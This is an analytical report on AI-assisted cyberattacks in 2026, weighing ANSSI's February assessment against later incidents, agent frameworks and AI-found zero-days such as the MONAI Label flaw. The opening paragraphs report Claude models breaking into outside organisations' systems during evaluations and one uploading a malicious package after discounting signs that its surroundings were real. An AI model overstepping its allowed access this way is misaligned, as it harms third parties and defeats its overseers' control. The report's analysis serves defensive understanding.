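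Anthropic disclosed at about the same time that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Markovic attributes this to a misconfiguration that left the test environment connected to the internet. By 9 September the company had disclosed four such incidents. Anthropic explained in its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless but found no attempt to conceal it.

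The Hugging Face incident is the year's most important case for assessing ANSSI's statement about "every stage". An agent got from a test environment into another company's production systems even though, unlike in the criminal and state attacks, nobody wanted the victim hacked. ANSSI's statement covered only what it had identified by February, so the incident does not make it false, but the statement no longer describes what AI systems can do.

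These incidents should not be counted as attacks, and they don't show that an ordinary criminal could do the same. A laboratory tests its own models, sometimes before anyone outside can use them, and can spend far more on computing than BabidiGhost did. The incidents are better evidence of what attackers may be able to do once similar models are widely available.

### France

France had no comparable case on record when ANSSI made its February assessment, and the incident figures published since then do not indicate one. Reported ransomware attacks fell about 9%, from 141 in 2024 to 128 in 2025. ANSSI observed that ransomware use appeared to be declining generally, while data theft had increased significantly. Criminals who steal data without encrypting it can still demand money, so extortion has not necessarily declined.

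ANSSI called the summer of 2026 "horrible", but the wave of attacks using Artex and similar tools began only in September, and investigators have not tied any French breach from that summer to an agent. Some of the attackers may well have used a language model to write a deceptive e-mail or a piece of code, which would have left little trace. But weak passwords and late updates are enough to explain a bad summer, as they were before generative AI existed.

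On 4 February 2026, ANSSI said that it knew of no AI-assisted attack on French actors "to date" (*à ce jour*). There has probably been one since then, whether or not ANSSI has been able to confirm it. Google listed French sites among the targets of the system it described in November, although they may not all have been compromised. Attackers have used agents successfully in Belgium, Switzerland and Spain, which all border France. BabidiGhost, who speaks French, attacked almost 20,000 Metabase installations, and it would be surprising if none of the 1,093 that were compromised were French. Hugging Face could be another example, but it is debatable whether a company founded in New York by three French entrepreneurs, with an office in Paris, counts as a "French actor".

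In October 2026 Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, argued that AI is a force multiplier for attackers but does not make impossible attacks possible. Most of the evidence supports him. The NCSC concluded in November that the new frameworks exploit familiar weaknesses and add speed and persistence at low cost, but no new capabilities. *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado* (Vázquez Paredes, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection authority had likewise said that AI creates no new threats but increases the speed and scale of known techniques. The security firm Eye Security, which dealt with an Artex attack lasting several days, found that agents take advantage of missing or weak protections but do not break those in place.

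The DIVD intrusion fits less well, because the agent got in through two unpublished flaws for which there was no fix to install. Still, a skilled person who knew of those flaws could have done the same thing more slowly.

Strubel's view is correct but incomplete, and it is less reassuring than it sounds. Many attacks were always possible but never happened because they were not worth anyone's time. Probing 20,000 organisations for weaknesses, and adapting to what was found at each one, used to require a paid team. That expense was a large part of what protected small organisations with poor security.

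## Software flaws found by AI

Most of the attacks in the autumn wave began with a weak password or a flaw that already had a fix. A flaw without a fix is worth more to an attacker, because even a careful organisation has no update to install. ANSSI discussed the search for such flaws separately in its February 2026 assessment, and was more sceptical about AI in this search than in any other part of the attack chain.

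Attacking a system through a new flaw takes several steps, and ANSSI's claims concern different ones. Someone must first find the flaw, usually by studying a program's code or testing how it reacts to unusual input. Someone must then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a system do something its owner did not allow. Security researchers also write exploits, often in a simple form called a proof of concept, to show that a flaw is real. An attack occurs only when someone runs the exploit on a system without permission. The work can stop after any step. Many flaws are of no practical use to an attacker, and an exploit that works on a test machine may fail on a server with different settings.

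ANSSI wrote that most AI systems, whether commercial, open-source or sold on criminal forums, were reportedly still too unstable and too limited to identify zero-day vulnerabilities quickly and in quantity. It added that finding a flaw and developing the proof of concept still depended on human skills. It also stated that there was at the time no proven case (*aucun cas avéré*) of anyone exploiting a zero-day found with a generative model. A footnote defines a zero-day as a flaw that was unpublished or had no fix when it was exploited, so the term can include publicly known flaws.

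### The evidence ANSSI relied on

ANSSI's main source was a test of about fifty models by the security firm Forescout. According to ANSSI's summary, only three produced a working exploit, and that took many hours. Forescout ran the tests between February and April 2025 and published the results in July, seven months before ANSSI's assessment.

The figure of three comes from Forescout's own summary, but it describes only the hardest of four tasks, two in finding flaws and two in writing exploits. Roughly half the models passed each flaw-finding task. About a third, including several "underground" models promoted for hacking, wrote a working exploit for the easier program, and three commercial models also wrote one for the harder program. The figure of "about fifty" is also high, because Forescout collected 23 underground models but could properly test only 11, which leaves about 44 models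 in all.

The test favoured the models in other ways. The flaw-finding tasks used pieces of code only about 350 lines long, and Forescout did not count how often a model reported a flaw that wasn't there. A person had to guide the models through the exploit tasks, correcting their reasoning and interpreting errors. Forescout used standard exercises with known answers, so none of the tasks involved a zero-day. The results were reasonable evidence that an opportunistic attacker could not yet rely on a chatbot, but they gave little indication of what a well-funded team could do with a specialised system.

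Forescout also warned that its findings might not last. Tasks that were difficult in February had become more feasible by April with the newest models. ANSSI did not repeat this warning.

ANSSI based its claim that there was no proven case on the same Forescout study and on an April 2025 article by the firm Platform Security. The article is about using AI to write an exploit for a flaw that already had a public identification number, so it is poor evidence on whether attackers were using AI to find new flaws. Forescout also made a narrower claim than ANSSI. It said it had seen no clear evidence of attackers using models to "reliably" discover and exploit new vulnerabilities, which a single success would not contradict. ANSSI may have known from its own investigations that there was still no case in February 2026, but it cited nothing later than July 2025.

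ANSSI did mention two AI systems that had succeeded in finding flaws. In November 2024 Google's Big Sleep had proved effective at finding vulnerabilities in source code. In June 2025 XBOW, a system built by former GitHub engineers to scan thousands of web applications at once, submitted hundreds of vulnerabilities, some of them critical, to bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws. ANSSI wrote that XBOW worked without human intervention, which seems to conflict with its statement a few lines earlier that finding a flaw still depended on human skills. In that statement ANSSI was probably referring to the models most attackers could obtain, and it probably regarded XBOW and Big Sleep as signs of what might come.

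### Mythos and the French response

Two months later, Anthropic unveiled the model Mythos Preview. The company warned that the model had found tens of thousands of bugs across nearly every operating system, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Anthropic at first gave access only to selected partners, so they could test and strengthen their software before attackers had anything similar.

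Campus Cyber's *Mythos and Other Frontier Models* (2026), a note published in May, took the announcement seriously but complained that Europeans could not check it. Almost all the information came from Anthropic and its partners, and the few other sources were American or British. One of these, the UK AI Security Institute, had tested Mythos and confirmed a significant improvement at both finding and exploiting flaws. Campus Cyber also pointed to security fixes for the Firefox browser resulting directly from AI-assisted discoveries. One American security firm said Mythos could do a year of human penetration testing in three weeks. Campus Cyber thought the steep curve mattered more than Mythos itself, which it called "another data point" on that curve.

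The note contains firmer forecasts than anything in ANSSI's assessment:

- A wave of zero-day discoveries could peak within three to six months, as AI uncovered old flaws in widely used software all at once.
- Open-source models equivalent to Mythos could be available by the end of 2026.
- The number of successful attacks would rise structurally, including on critical systems, because software suppliers and their customers could not fix flaws as quickly as AI found them.

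Campus Cyber conceded that AI still accounted for a small part of observed incidents, but it advised organisations to rehearse for the simultaneous discovery of about twenty zero-days in a single critical application.

Forescout's own follow-up soon made the evidence ANSSI had used out of date. TechInformed reported that when the firm repeated and extended its tests in 2026, every model completed the flaw-finding tasks and half wrote working exploits on their own, without complex prompting. TechInformed compared that half with the 93% that had failed at exploit development a year earlier, which exaggerates the change because the 93% refers to the harder exploit task. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* explains that half the new models produced a *simple* exploit and only two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, managed the complex one. The success rate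 on the simple task rose from about a third to a half, but the bigger change is that the models no longer needed a person to guide them.

The most advanced laboratories were further ahead. In October, an unreleased Anthropic model combined flaws into five working attacks on major platforms in laboratory tests, according to *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026). In November, OpenAI used an automated system to reproduce 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system and write working exploits for 948 of them. *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (The Hacker News, 2026) put the cost at $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per exploit. These exploits are useful only to an intruder who already has limited access to a machine and wants full control.

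Early users of Mythos told Axios that they still had to direct the model and check its results. But ANSSI's general statement that finding and proving a flaw depend on human skills was out of date within months, at least for the best models.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, caused the most alarm. Researchers reported the flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, after auditing PHP with AI models, and PHP released fixes on 21 October. AI does not deserve all the credit, because a small team of maintainers had known of the problem long before it became public, according to Ferreira (2026) in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

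Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reported that somebody tried to use the flaws on 17 October, before the fixes came out and four days before public disclosure. The attempt reached Amazon's network of decoy servers through a commercial service that hides the sender's address. The sender may have been an attacker who had heard of the flaws or found them independently, or a researcher testing an exploit. Mass activity began shortly after the fixes appeared, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

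Most attempts to exploit the PHP flaws achieved nothing. By 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The only confirmed successes were 35 break-ins to decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy targets. Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

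Reports of victims followed almost immediately. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported 25 compromised servers and described the exploit as AI-assisted. The damage was serious for those organisations but small given how widely the software was used. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted to "Black October".

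The breach is a doubtful counterexample to ANSSI's claim. AI had helped find the flaws, but they were public and had a fix from 21 October, so an intrusion after that date did not exploit a zero-day in ANSSI's sense.

### A zero-day found by attackers' agents

A case that Google reported in May came closer. Criminals had used AI to develop a working exploit for an unknown flaw in a popular open-source administration tool, and planned to use it on many targets at once. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) described this as the first confirmed case of its kind. The criminals' mistakes probably interfered with their plan, and Google warned the supplier, which fixed the flaw. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reported that Google did not believe its own model, Gemini, was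 involved. ANSSI's statement still held because the exploit had no confirmed victim.

In September, a suspected China-linked attacker gave AI agents a list of servers at East Asian universities and told them to take control of the servers. The attack became public on 20 November, when Amazon published its findings. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source penetration-testing framework similar to Artex. One target used MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the program and began exploiting it about 11 minutes after they started to explore the software. In a later session they took full control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026).

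The evidence is unusually good because the attacker left the agents' control panel on the internet without a password. Amazon could read the instructions, the agents' settings and the record of what the agents did. Unlike the investigators in ANSSI's cases, it therefore had both the attacker's requests and their results.

Other organisations confirmed parts of the account. MONAI Label's maintainers confirmed the flaw and corrected the source code on 19 October. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reported that the American agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November, citing evidence of active exploitation. Amazon is the only source for the claim that the agents discovered the flaw themselves, but it published a detailed account, and the agents' own records are about the best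 evidence possible.

The September attack means that "no proven case" is no longer accurate, but it does not show that ANSSI was wrong seven months earlier, in February. The break-in at the Dutch institute DIVD, also in September, is weaker evidence because an agent can use a zero-day that a person found.

The MONAI Label case is weaker evidence against ANSSI's other claim, that models could not find zero-days quickly and in quantity. The agents were quick, taking 11 minutes, but they found only one flaw, in specialised research software that requires no login by default. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also spent about 16 hours on a database at one university and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on a server at another, both without success. Better evidence of quantity comes from XBOW, Mythos and other systems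 that belong to defenders or AI companies.

### More flaws and more attacks

The wave of discoveries that Campus Cyber expected seems to have arrived. By mid-November 2026, the number of vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, according to the French technology site Clubic. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

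If that percentage applies to the whole count, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, against fewer than 700 of those from 2025, so the number of exploited flaws would have roughly doubled along with the total. The 2026 figure could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in the autumn, and VulnCheck can count only exploitation that somebody has noticed.

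Neither figure measures successful attacks. The MONAI Label flaw counts as one exploited vulnerability and has one confirmed victim, while BabidiGhost took over more than a thousand systems without any zero-day. Most of the autumn's AI-assisted attacks did not need a zero-day either, so the growth in attacks is due more to cheap agents than to newly discovered flaws. The figures for 2026 do not establish Campus Cyber's claim that more discoveries will lead to more successful attacks, though it may yet prove right.

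A larger number of recorded flaws can be good news, because when a defender finds an old flaw and users install the fix, attackers have one fewer way in. Until users install it, though, they are at risk, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google reported in November that attackers' agents had worked out exploits from published fixes and used them in real attacks. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) also covered this finding. Some users also have to wait for a fixed version. On 21 November, a month after MONAI Label's maintainers had corrected the source code, there was still no new version to install.
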